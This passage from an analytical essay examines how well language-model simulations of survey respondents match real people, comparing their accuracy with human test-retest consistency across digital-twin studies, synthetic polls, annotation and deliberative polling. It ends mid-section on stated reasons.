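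*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) calls this the human floor and describes it as the error a perfect simulator of the population would have. That is true of a simulator that draws a random sample of answers, as the paper's does. But a model that predicted the population's exact percentages could have a lower error. Against one sample of 100 people, its average error would be about 4 points instead of 5.6, because only the human sample would contain chance variation.

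A model's score should be judged against a human score from a similar comparison. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops dying after a drought. They then had 30 new participants rate 30 of the same items, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98.

Park and colleagues instead compared the same people's answers two weeks apart. The average earth mover's distance was 0.03 steps, compared with 0.16 for their best prompted simulations. Using the same people was reasonable because the simulations represented those specific people. Two different samples of the public would normally differ by more, so 0.03 would be too strict a standard for a model of the general population.

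Distances in percentage points or scale steps can be hard to interpret. Huang, Wu and Wang, in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, propose measuring a model by how many simulated answers a researcher can safely use. If a model is 5 points off, a poll of 10,000 simulated people will have a margin of error of about 1 point, which is too narrow to include the right result. A poll of 100 will have a margin of about 10 points, which is wide enough to include it. A worse model can supply fewer simulated answers before the margin of error becomes misleadingly small.

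Adding random answers can improve some scores without making a model more realistic. Bang and colleagues found that language models made simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues too strongly correlated. Random answers weaken every correlation, which brings them closer to the human ones, but they also make each simulated person less consistent than a real one. Bang and colleagues therefore compared methods at the same level of test-retest reliability, so that a model couldn't get a better score by answering more randomly.

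### Annotators who label the same thing twice

People's judgments also serve as ground truth when annotators label texts or choose between chatbot replies. If three out of five annotators call a comment offensive, the five may firmly disagree, or they may all be unsure. A model that predicts individual annotators could be right every time in the first case but only 60% of the time in the second.

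The usual terms can blur this difference. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) defines human label variation as plausible variation in annotation, and its possible causes include genuine disagreement and an annotator's own uncertainty. The paper was meant to stop researchers from treating every minority label as a mistake. But researchers can separate these two causes only by asking the same annotator again.

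Suppose two annotators choosing between two labels disagree on 40% of comments, while one annotator who labels the same comments twice changes 30% of the labels. Then only a quarter of the disagreement (1 − 30/40) reflects lasting differences between annotators. The rest is inconsistency that would appear even if everyone had the same views.

Some evidence suggests that annotators differ in lasting ways. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that four annotators differed in how often they used each label, and one chose "neutral" more than the others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement in its case study to such stable tendencies. But a stable tendency isn't necessarily an opinion about the text. An annotator may favor "neutral" out of habit, much as some survey respondents agree with every statement.

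Studies that repeat items find very different amounts of inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of the 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Some of the changes were small, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change. The study then tested models only on strong preferences. This gives cleaner labels, but the scores don't show how models handle close calls.

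Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much steadier. When they saw the same pair of responses again in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.69 for the form of the responses but only 0.45 for their meaning. So people can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other.

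An annotator's labels can also drift in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators judge phrases from research papers and secretly repeated 80 items. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them, and the other on 67. One of the two also became more willing to label phrases "annoying". That annotator's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. Averaging more of that annotator's labels wouldn't remove this drift.

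In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a single expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The labels followed much the same sequence both times but started one step apart. Counting each changed label as a separate random error would make the two readings look less alike than they were.

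Another approach is to have annotators review their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. When they later reviewed these explanations, they found errors of their own in 188 of 500 items, and their colleagues rejected labels in 258. We can't tell from either figure how many labels were wrong, because colleagues may reject a reasonable minority view, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes accept a label they wouldn't give again.

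Most of the data used to train chatbots on human preferences can't be used to answer these questions, because the same person rarely rates the same reply twice in the more widely used datasets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found one annotator who had rated the same reply 87 one time and 54 another, but it used datasets chosen specially for their repeat ratings.

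## What tests of language models against people have found

Park and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether a language model can answer for a particular person. Each of their 1,052 American participants first spoke for about two hours with an automated interviewer, which asked about their life and views and made up its own follow-up questions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, completed a personality questionnaire, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

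Park and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and had it answer as that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. They also fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. This table shows how often each method picked a person's exact answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

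| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Demographics, fine-tuned model | 62.2% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
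| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using people's demographic details improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over predicting the most common answer for everybody. Using interviews and survey answers improved it much more. If nobody's opinion changed in the two weeks, the best attainable accuracy is between 79.5% and 89%. On that assumption, the simulations that used both interviews and survey answers closed between 45% and 67% of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the most common answer and the best attainable accuracy, and the fine-tuned model closed between 53% and 79%.

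The first version of this study, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85%. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by people's retest accuracy, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The same calculation would give the 2026 simulations 92%, but it would also give 75% to a method that predicts the most common answer for everybody and uses no information about individuals.

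Much of the benefit of an interview comes from things people happen to mention. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions, and information from which the model could infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who said she was a full-time student probably didn't have a supervisor at work. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy even less, so the model was relying mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

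The results therefore depend on how closely the interview matches the questions. Park and colleagues warn that it wouldn't be worth interviewing people about fashion to predict how they exercise.

Conventional statistical methods did about as well as the best prompted simulations. Decision trees that used demographics and survey answers were right 72.6% of the time, but they had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. A language model can predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked yet, which is the main reason researchers are interested in using one.

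### Games played for money

Interviews and survey answers didn't help simulations predict what people did with money in the five games. In one game, a participant decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were from the real choices. The average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics, 0.29 for those that also had interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

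People were not very consistent in these games either. Their choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average, so a person's first choices predicted their later ones only moderately better than the average did. Human inconsistency can explain why nobody could predict the choices very accurately, but not why the simulations failed to improve on the average. Park and colleagues attribute that failure to hyper-rationality, meaning that the simulated people made choices closer to the ones that earn the most money.

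The fine-tuned models had lower errors, 0.24 and 0.25, but they did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. This can beat guessing the mean because the median is the single guess with the lowest average error.

Three members of the team co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people. A fourth owns shares in Simile, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Other academics can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulations' answers, but not to the interviews.

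### Digital twins in new experiments

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular real person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for making digital twins. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and choices about money. They held back 88 questions, from a shopping task and classic experiments on biased reasoning, and repeated them in a final session at least two weeks later.

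The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, scored 71.7%, and people's own retest accuracy was 81.7%. Both figures give partial credit on numerical questions, so an answer one step away on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate. Random answers scored 59.2% on this measure. The twins therefore got a little over half of the way from random answers to people's own consistency. The ratio of 88% that Toubia and colleagues report sounds more impressive because random answers would already have a ratio of 72%.

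The twins reproduced only about half of the known experimental effects, often because their answers showed better reasoning or more knowledge than people's. For example, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, compared with about 10% of people.

The twins also never matched probabilities. On a question that tests for this, every twin chose the strategy most likely to succeed, whereas only about 30% of people did. Jenke and King suspect that probability matching is an important reason people contradict themselves. If they are right, twins like these lack one cause of human inconsistency, even if a researcher adds enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as people.

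Peng and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or accept being hired by an algorithm. Some of the studies used material that had never been published, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have seen the results. This table shows how well the model predicted people's answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
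|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All their answers to the earlier questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers about a person barely improved the twins' accuracy but raised the correlation between their predictions and people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over events at 2 and 4. Twins based only on demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins that also had the extra answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

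*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compared the accuracy of 0.748 favourably with the retest accuracy of 0.817 from the original dataset. That retest used different questions, so 0.817 may be too high or too low a standard for the new ones. It also doesn't apply to the correlation.

Inconsistency in people's own answers probably makes the twins look less accurate than they are, but it can't be the main reason for their poor results. As a rough estimate, if half the variation in people's answers were random, a perfect predictor of each person's average answer would reach a correlation of 0.71, and correcting for this would raise the twins' correlation from 0.197 to 0.28. If three-quarters were random, the corrected figure would still be only 0.39.

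A better explanation is that people's earlier answers contained little information about how they would answer the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal information plus up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as this model did when trained on about 180 people's answers. Newer or different language models, including GPT-5, didn't do better than GPT-4.1.

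This also helps explain why Peng and colleagues' results differ from those of Park and colleagues. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own answers. Park and colleagues found the same for simulations based on demographics, but the reverse for simulations based on interviews and survey answers, which agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64% of the time. Park and colleagues used a later model, but they also had an easier task, because they predicted answers to one part of a social survey from answers to the rest of it. Peng and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to how digital twins respond to questions about something new.

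### Groups that are harder to predict

The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suggest that the data used to train language models may represent these people better.

Simulations may predict some groups better than others partly because some groups answer more consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on interviews and survey answers were 5.2 percentage points more accurate for the political group they predicted best than for the one they predicted worst. The two groups' own retest agreement also differed by 5.2 points. Between levels of education, the simulations' accuracy differed by 2.7 points and people's own consistency by 3.5.

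Alwin and Krosnick found that people with less schooling give less reliable answers, so any predictor should be somewhat less accurate for them. To show that a model misrepresents a group, a researcher needs to compare the model's accuracy for that group with the group's own retest agreement. On that comparison, demographic simulations still look biased, because their accuracy differed by 7.9 points between political groups.

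### Synthetic opinion polls

A model that often misjudges individuals could still get a country's percentages right if its errors cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, tested this by having digital twins answer three of Pew's national surveys. The twins ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was set to do little reasoning and given detailed profile information.

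The synthetic results differed from the real ones by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The error was 11.3 points in a January survey about the Trump administration, Greenland and data centres, and 11.2 points in an April survey about presidential approval, Iran and sleep. It was largest, at 14.7 points, in a March survey that included questions testing knowledge of international affairs and the US Constitution. The model may have answered too many of these questions correctly, as the twins did when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

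The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 points for Black adults. The model often assigned nearly everyone in a group a view that was common in that group or that people associate with it.

| Group and answer | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 97% | 42% |
| Hispanic adults who think Spanish classes in schools are extremely important | 72% | 32% |
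| Democrats who think it is bad for the country that some people have a billion dollars | 86% | 45% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 95% | 58% |

Chance differences between samples can't explain errors this large. Two polls of an evenly divided public would differ by 12 points on average only if each had about 21 respondents.

People's inconsistency can't explain them either. Wavering doesn't change a large survey's percentages, and only mistakes by people with definite opinions push a lopsided result towards 50%. So we can imagine that everyone has a definite opinion, the synthetic respondents report these opinions perfectly, and only the real people make mistakes.

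About 10% of people change their answer when asked a familiar question again, so about 5% of answers to such questions would be mistakes. The real survey would be at most 5 points off, even if the whole country agreed. If 23% of people changed their answer, as in Jenke and King's surveys, about 13% of answers would be mistakes. An average error of 12 points would then require about 97% of the public to be on the same side of every question.

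The World Cup result rules out random mistakes more directly. If 97% of Hispanic adults were really likely to follow the tournament, random mistakes could lower the survey figure towards 50% but not below it. Mistakes could explain the result on Israel only if about 41% of Republicans' answers were wrong, and then nearly half of Republicans would change their answer when asked again. A lasting bias in people's answers is generally harder to rule out, but it is hard to see why Hispanic adults would understate their interest in football by 55 points.

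The synthetic respondents also gave too few "not sure" answers. On the World Cup question, 8% of Hispanic adults and 4% of other adults said they weren't sure, compared with 0% of synthetic respondents in both groups. This explains little of the error, because leaving out the Hispanic adults who weren't sure raises the real share likely to follow the tournament only from 42% to 46%.

Pew depends on human respondents, so it has some interest in showing that they are still needed. Companies that sell synthetic samples have a more direct interest in the opposite conclusion. Toubia and colleagues list ten such firms, including the large polling company Ipsos. Pew's choice of scoring method can't explain the errors of 40 or 50 points, but its overall figure comes from one model prompted in one way, and a different set-up might do better.

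### Opinions that go together too neatly

Even if a model gets the percentages right, its combinations of opinions may be wrong. Bang and colleagues tested for this with three American surveys and three models: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-6.1-Sol. They told each model a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then asked it about subjects such as climate policy, veterans' care, abortion and taxes.

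Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in people's, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. In Converse's terms, the simulated publics' opinions followed "what goes with what" far more closely than the real public's do. For example, a simulated Democrat who wanted stricter climate policy would almost always hold the usual Democratic view on taxes too, whereas many real Democrats wouldn't.

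GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, had the highest figures. But it answered all of a person's questions at once, while the other two answered each question separately. Seeing its earlier answers may have made its later ones more consistent, so its higher figures are weak evidence that better models have stronger party stereotypes.

Some of the excess could come from random errors in people's answers. If the models made no such errors, a ratio of 1.6 could be explained by human answers with a reliability of about 0.63, which is close to typical for attitude questions in the General Social Survey. Explaining a ratio of 4.6 would require a reliability as low as 0.22.

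But this explanation fails for Qwen and Gemma, because their answers also contained random error. In the survey that Bang and colleagues used to compare methods, Qwen's simulated people were about half as reliable as real people, and Gemma's were about as reliable as real people. If randomness were the only difference, Qwen's correlations should have been weaker than people's.

Park and colleagues found the same problem, and found that more information about each person reduces it. The average correlation between two survey questions was 0.36 in simulations based on demographics, 0.21 in simulations based on interviews and survey answers, and 0.12 in people. People's answers correlated at about 0.76 from one session to the next, so correcting for their inconsistency would raise the 0.12 to only about 0.16. That inconsistency might therefore explain nearly half of the gap between people and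 the best-informed simulations, but only about a sixth of the gap for the demographic ones.

*Plausible but Not Valid* ran a broader check of this kind on 37 models. Each model received profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and answered the same 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance. The check combined six kinds of similarity to human data into a score between 0 and 1. The best model scored 0.81, and the employees' own answers scored 0.89.

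A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that involves no language model, scored 0.82. It reproduces how often people give each answer and how their answers correlate. It needs real people's answers to the same questions, which buyers of synthetic respondents presumably hope to avoid collecting. Still, the result shows that a language model can produce plausible completed questionnaires without adding anything to what a simple method can extract from a few real ones.

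The audit also tested how well the synthetic data would work for research. A formula fitted to the synthetic answers predicted real employees' scores less accurately than guessing the average for everyone, while one fitted to human answers explained 28% of the variation. The synthetic data also showed statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent from the human data. The study had only 263 employees, who answered during Lithuania's first pandemic lockdown, so its exact scores may not carry over to other surveys. But the models' excessive consistency matches what Bang and colleagues found in American political surveys.

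### Why adding randomness doesn't help

The easiest way to weaken these correlations is to make the model answer more randomly. Researchers can do this by raising its temperature setting, which makes unlikely answers more common.

In a hypothetical case, views on two issues correlate at 0.40 among simulated people who always repeat their answers, and at 0.20 among real people. If the researcher adds enough randomness to cut the simulated people's reliability from 1 to 0.5, their correlation falls to 0.20 and the two populations appear to match. But the simulated people still have exaggerated party loyalties, which they now express less reliably.

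Raising Qwen's temperature cut the correlations between unrelated issues from 1.21 to 0.86 times the human level (after Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to match each party's real percentages). It also cut reliability from 52% to 34% of the human level. Telling the model that people hold mixed views, or giving each simulated person a life story, similarly reduced reliability.

Over ten days, 8.1% of real people's answers moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies, the figure was 14.9% to 18.1% for people simulated by Qwen. A researcher who used these simulated people in a panel study would find about twice as much opinion change as there really was, and nothing would have caused the change.

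Gemma behaved differently because it tended to put most of its probability on a single answer. Raising the temperature therefore did little to hide the problem. The correlations fell only from 2.03 to 1.92 times the human level, and reliability from 98% to 90%.

Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave simulated people lasting differences. They assigned each person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which that person disagrees with their party, and then made the answers less random. People with little interest in politics departed from their party most often. On Qwen, these changes brought the correlations to 1.10 times the human level and reliability to 95% of the human level. On Gemma, the correlations were still 1.30 times the human level, and the simulated people were more consistent than real ones.

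The method follows Achen rather than Converse, since it gives uninterested people unusual but stable opinions instead of random ones. Its success doesn't settle their dispute, because Bang and colleagues chose the settings partly to match human reliability. They also drew the lasting differences at random, so the method can simulate a more realistic public but can't identify which particular Democrat opposes stricter climate policy.

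### Whether the right people waver

Jenke and King found that synthetic respondents were too consistent. They used Claude to create 1,500 of them, matched to their human respondents on characteristics such as age, income, party and vote in 2024, and gave them the same survey. Instability was well below the human level. (They did this to check for bots. If chatbots had been filling in the surveys, people's answers would probably have looked steadier than they did.)

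Models can therefore be more or less consistent than people, depending on the model and its settings. A company could adjust those settings until its synthetic respondents changed 23% of their answers, like the people in Jenke and King's surveys, but that wouldn't show that the model varies as people do. Some people hardly ever change their answers and others answer almost at random, and the same person can be firm about abortion and unsure about housing. A synthetic public in which everyone was equally changeable would match the average but miss the differences between people.

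A better test would be to ask real people the same questions several times and check whether the model's forecasts were less certain for those who changed their answers. Park and colleagues have done part of this by having the model state the probability that each of 200 participants would give each answer. But they scored the forecasts against only one answer per question. A forecast of 60% might mean that the person wavers, or that she has a firm view the model can't predict with confidence. Distinguishing the two requires repeated answers from the same person.

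### Reactions to wording and framing

People's answers depend partly on how a question is worded and what comes before it, so a faithful simulation should react to the same changes by about the same amount. Early tests found that models didn't. In 2024 Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues gave models pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to affect people's answers. The models' answers generally didn't shift as people's do, but they did change in response to spelling mistakes that made no significant difference to people.

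In the same year, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner found that many models answering a US census survey favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the options to remove this bias, the models' answers were close to random. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

In newer tests, simulated people tend to react in the right direction but far too strongly. Bang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people read a news-style message about a subject such as crime or health care, then rated federal spending. A message moved real people's opinions on its subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It moved the opinions of people simulated from demographics by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. Giving the simulated people lasting differences reduced these effects, but the effects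 were still at least three times too large.

Park and colleagues' five experiments had similar results. Demographic simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations with interviews and survey answers by 4.9. In one experiment, on willingness to harm people described in dehumanising terms, real participants showed no significant effect, but the demographic simulations produced one.

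Part of the exaggeration comes from how researchers measure effects. They usually divide the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them, so the same difference counts as a larger effect when people within each group answer more alike. On the General Social Survey, answers in the demographic simulations were 70% as spread out as human answers. The same narrowing in the experiments would inflate effects by a factor of 1.4, which is too little to explain all of the exaggeration, so the simulated people must also have reacted more strongly than real people.

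The simulations were better at ranking the effects. Across the five experiments, the sizes of the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92, though five is a small sample for a correlation. A researcher might reasonably use such a model to choose which of several messages to test on people, but not to decide how many people to recruit. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who overestimated an effect by a factor of 4.9 would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

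Famous experiments can also make a model look more human than it is. Peng and colleagues tested whether their twins tended to stick with the default option. The twins did so strongly in a version based on a classic study, but not in an unpublished version, which suggests that the model had learned the classic result from its training data. The same could happen with the experiments that compare "forbid" with "not allow", or "welfare" with "assistance to the poor", since textbooks have described them for decades. A model may reproduce their results from those descriptions without having learned how people respond to wording.

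## Which part of an opinion should count, and for what purpose

Most of the tests in the last section scored models against the answer a person gave on a particular day. That answer is only one facet of an opinion, meaning one piece of evidence for what the person thinks, and other facets may conflict with it. Suppose we know the following about the woman from the congestion-charge example.

| Facet | Her record |
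|---|---|
| The answer given now | No |
| The average over occasions and wordings | Yes eight times in ten to a "charge", three times in ten to a "tax" |
| The answer after information and discussion | Yes, if night workers don't have to pay |
| Behaviour | Drives into the centre four nights a week; voted for a councillor who opposes the charge |
| General principles | People should pay for the pollution they cause |
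| Stated reasons | The charge would make the air cleaner |

### Today's answer and the average

The best argument for counting the answer a respondent gives today is that she chose it herself. If we use anything else, somebody has to decide which of her answers to discount. Election officials likewise count a ballot as the voter marked it, even if she would have marked it differently the day before.

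But today's answer depends partly on chance, since the pollster would have heard "yes" on most other days. This matters less in a large survey than in a decision about one person. When a lot depends on a single answer, we can ask again later, much as many countries let people cancel certain contracts within a few days of signing.

Averaging answers over many days removes most of the random variation, and averaging over wordings makes the result depend less on any one question. But the result still depends on which wordings the researcher chooses. The woman's average for "charge" and "tax" is 55% in favour. If the researcher adds another unfavourable wording that also gets 30%, the average falls to 47% and she counts as an opponent.

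An average can also be a view she would never endorse. Suppose that on half the days she wants a £10 charge, because it would pay for new buses, and on the other half she wants no charge. The average is £5, which would cost drivers money without paying for the buses, and she would reject it every day. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how often she gives each answer.

### The answer after information and discussion

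Many people answer polls about policies they have barely considered, so their answers after learning more may be a better guide to what they want. *Deliberative Distortions?* calls the ideal "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe these, but the political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to get closer to them. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants arguments on each side, bring them together to discuss the issue in moderated groups and put questions to experts, and survey them again.

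The best-known example is America in One Room, described in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024). In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 844 answered much the same questions without taking part.

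Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. On 20 of these, the two parties' average ratings moved significantly closer together. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's opinions hardly changed, so ordinary response instability can't explain these shifts.

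We can't estimate one person's considered answer by adding the group's average change to her first answer. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that deliberation changes who agrees with whom and doesn't simply shift everyone together. Asking people whether they changed their minds doesn't work well either. After two events in Finland, one with 135 people on nuclear power and one with 207 on immigration, participants were generally unaware of how their opinions had changed, though they were more likely to notice if they had switched sides.

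### Who chooses the information

The main objection to considered answers is that they depend on who chose the information. A briefing about children with asthma and one about nurses on night shifts could both be accurate and still lead the woman to different conclusions about the charge.

Fishkin and colleagues had an advisory committee whose members held differing views check the briefing materials, and they chose experts who disagreed. These precautions make one-sided answers less likely, but someone still has to decide which questions to discuss. The choice of participants matters too. *What Would Dahl Say?* points out that adults whose children have left school may suggest different ways of framing education policy.

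People might also change their answers to fit in with their group. The data for *Deliberative Distortions?* cover 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. The published version, *Deliberative Distortions*, reports only faint signs that group members became more alike, and groups tended slightly towards moderation. This is good evidence that strong conformity is uncommon in deliberative polls, but these polls have trained moderators and confidential questionnaires, which most political conversations lack.

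Lupia, in *The problems of deliberative polls*, objects that organisers often can't say whether the briefings, the presentations or the conversations had an effect. When experiments gave people only the information, their opinions changed little or not at all, which suggests that conversation is important. In one national event, persuasion between participants explained most of the change in opinion, and gains in knowledge explained less. That is somewhat reassuring if people were responding to good arguments, but it also means that the woman's considered answer may depend on who sat at her table.

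An AI system that guides people's thinking raises the same problem. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) acknowledges that a change of opinion after such guidance could come from reflection or from steering by the AI. On average, opinions changed no more with AI guidance than in the experiment's two other conditions, which is evidence against steering in one direction. But an AI could push some people one way and others the opposite way without affecting the average. When the groups then met, the gap between their most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had prepared with the AI, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other conditions.

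### Whether considered opinions last

Ten months after the Dallas weekend, participants' opinions on the 26 polarised proposals had moved much of the way back. Some differences from their original views remained, but Fishkin and colleagues report that these appear to "wash out" in comparison with the control group. (A summary of the research, Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, gives a more favourable account, in which the remaining differences were still significant against the controls.)

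Other events had longer-lasting effects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* describes a June 2023 online event about elections and voting. The lab's follow-up, *America in One Room*, surveyed participants again about three months later. Support for restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison rose from 50% to 65%, then fell to 58%, so about half of the increase remained. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%.

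These figures probably overstate how durable the changes were across the whole event, because the follow-up reports the policy changes that were still significant after three months. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* reports more mixed results from a six-day event on energy and climate. Opinions changed in only two of five policy areas, but those changes were still there six months later.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that later reversals don't matter for public consultation, because a government consults a deliberating sample to learn what people recommend while the arguments are fresh, and memories naturally fade afterwards. Their argument is persuasive for much the same reason that a jury's verdict stands after the jurors have forgotten the evidence.

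It is a weaker argument for treating the considered answer as what someone really thinks. If the woman supports the charge for a week after an event and opposes it for the next ten months, she may have forgotten good arguments, or the people she met may have influenced her temporarily. We can't tell which from her change of mind alone.

The weekend may have affected how people voted even though its effect on their policy opinions faded. A year later, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The margin of error on that 24.4-point difference is roughly 11 or 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If everyone had chosen one of the two candidates, the difference would mean that about 12 more people in every 100 chose Biden among the participants than in the control group.

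People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics might have voted differently from others anyway. To check, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict participants' votes from their characteristics before the event, including their opinions of Trump and Biden. The predictions worked well for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with moderate to somewhat left-leaning policy views.

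Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, became more confident that their political opinions were worth hearing, and later learned more about politics. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both participants' engagement and their votes.

### What people do

Behaviour often takes time or money, so it can reveal commitments that people exaggerate or hide in a survey. A man who says he supports a charity but never gives it anything may care less about it than he claims.

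The objection is that behaviour also reflects habit and constraint. The woman drives into the centre because no buses run when her hospital shift starts. She may have voted for the councillor because of his views on schools. Even if she could take a bus, she could drive and still support the charge, because taking one car off the road would barely affect the air, while taking thousands off would make a real difference.

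A researcher can partly answer this by looking at choices where she had realistic alternatives. If she also drives on her days off, when there are buses, convenience or habit probably matters more than the night shift. But we still learn more about how she likes to travel than about what she thinks the city should do. Behaviour isn't always stable or easy to predict either, as Park and colleagues found with games played for money.

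People's descriptions of their own behaviour can also differ from what they do. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, compared the two for 20 employees of a large organisation. Their system, ASPECT, used a language model to read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and work chats and to rate the person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements such as "I like to talk a lot". The employees rated themselves on the same statements.

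ASPECT's rating matched the person's own exactly 23.8% of the time, and the two differed by 1.39 points on average. Two random ratings, with each number equally likely, would match 20% of the time and differ by 1.6 points on average. ASPECT was better at identifying which statements fitted a person more than others, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the person's own.

Participants then reviewed the ratings alongside examples from their messages and meetings. Shang and colleagues counted 411 reviews, each of one trait, such as talkativeness or humour. People defended their own rating in 142 reviews and changed it in 73, adopting ASPECT's view in 31 and choosing a compromise in 42. The number of compromises is uncertain because the paper gives it as 99 elsewhere.

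Some people had misjudged themselves. One learned from the examples that they made colleagues laugh more often than they had thought. Others accepted the evidence but disagreed with the conclusion drawn from it. One participant who dominated conversations explained that directing them was part of the job, and another said of their structured style at work, "This is... not really who I am."

ASPECT made mistakes too. It took sarcasm literally and attributed other people's comments to the host of a meeting. It also overestimated how precisely people communicate, probably because they edit their work messages. Participants may also have deferred to it because it chose which examples they saw. The ratings were about communication style, so we can't tell from the study how often people would revise a political opinion after seeing their own record.

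### Stated reasons

The best argument for counting stated reasons is that they help predict when a person's opinion would change, for example whether the woman would still support the charge if every car were electric.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain who should get a donated kidney. The interviewers first asked which facts about patients should matter, then presented three pairs of patients, two of them from Boerstler and colleagues' study of unstable moral judgments.

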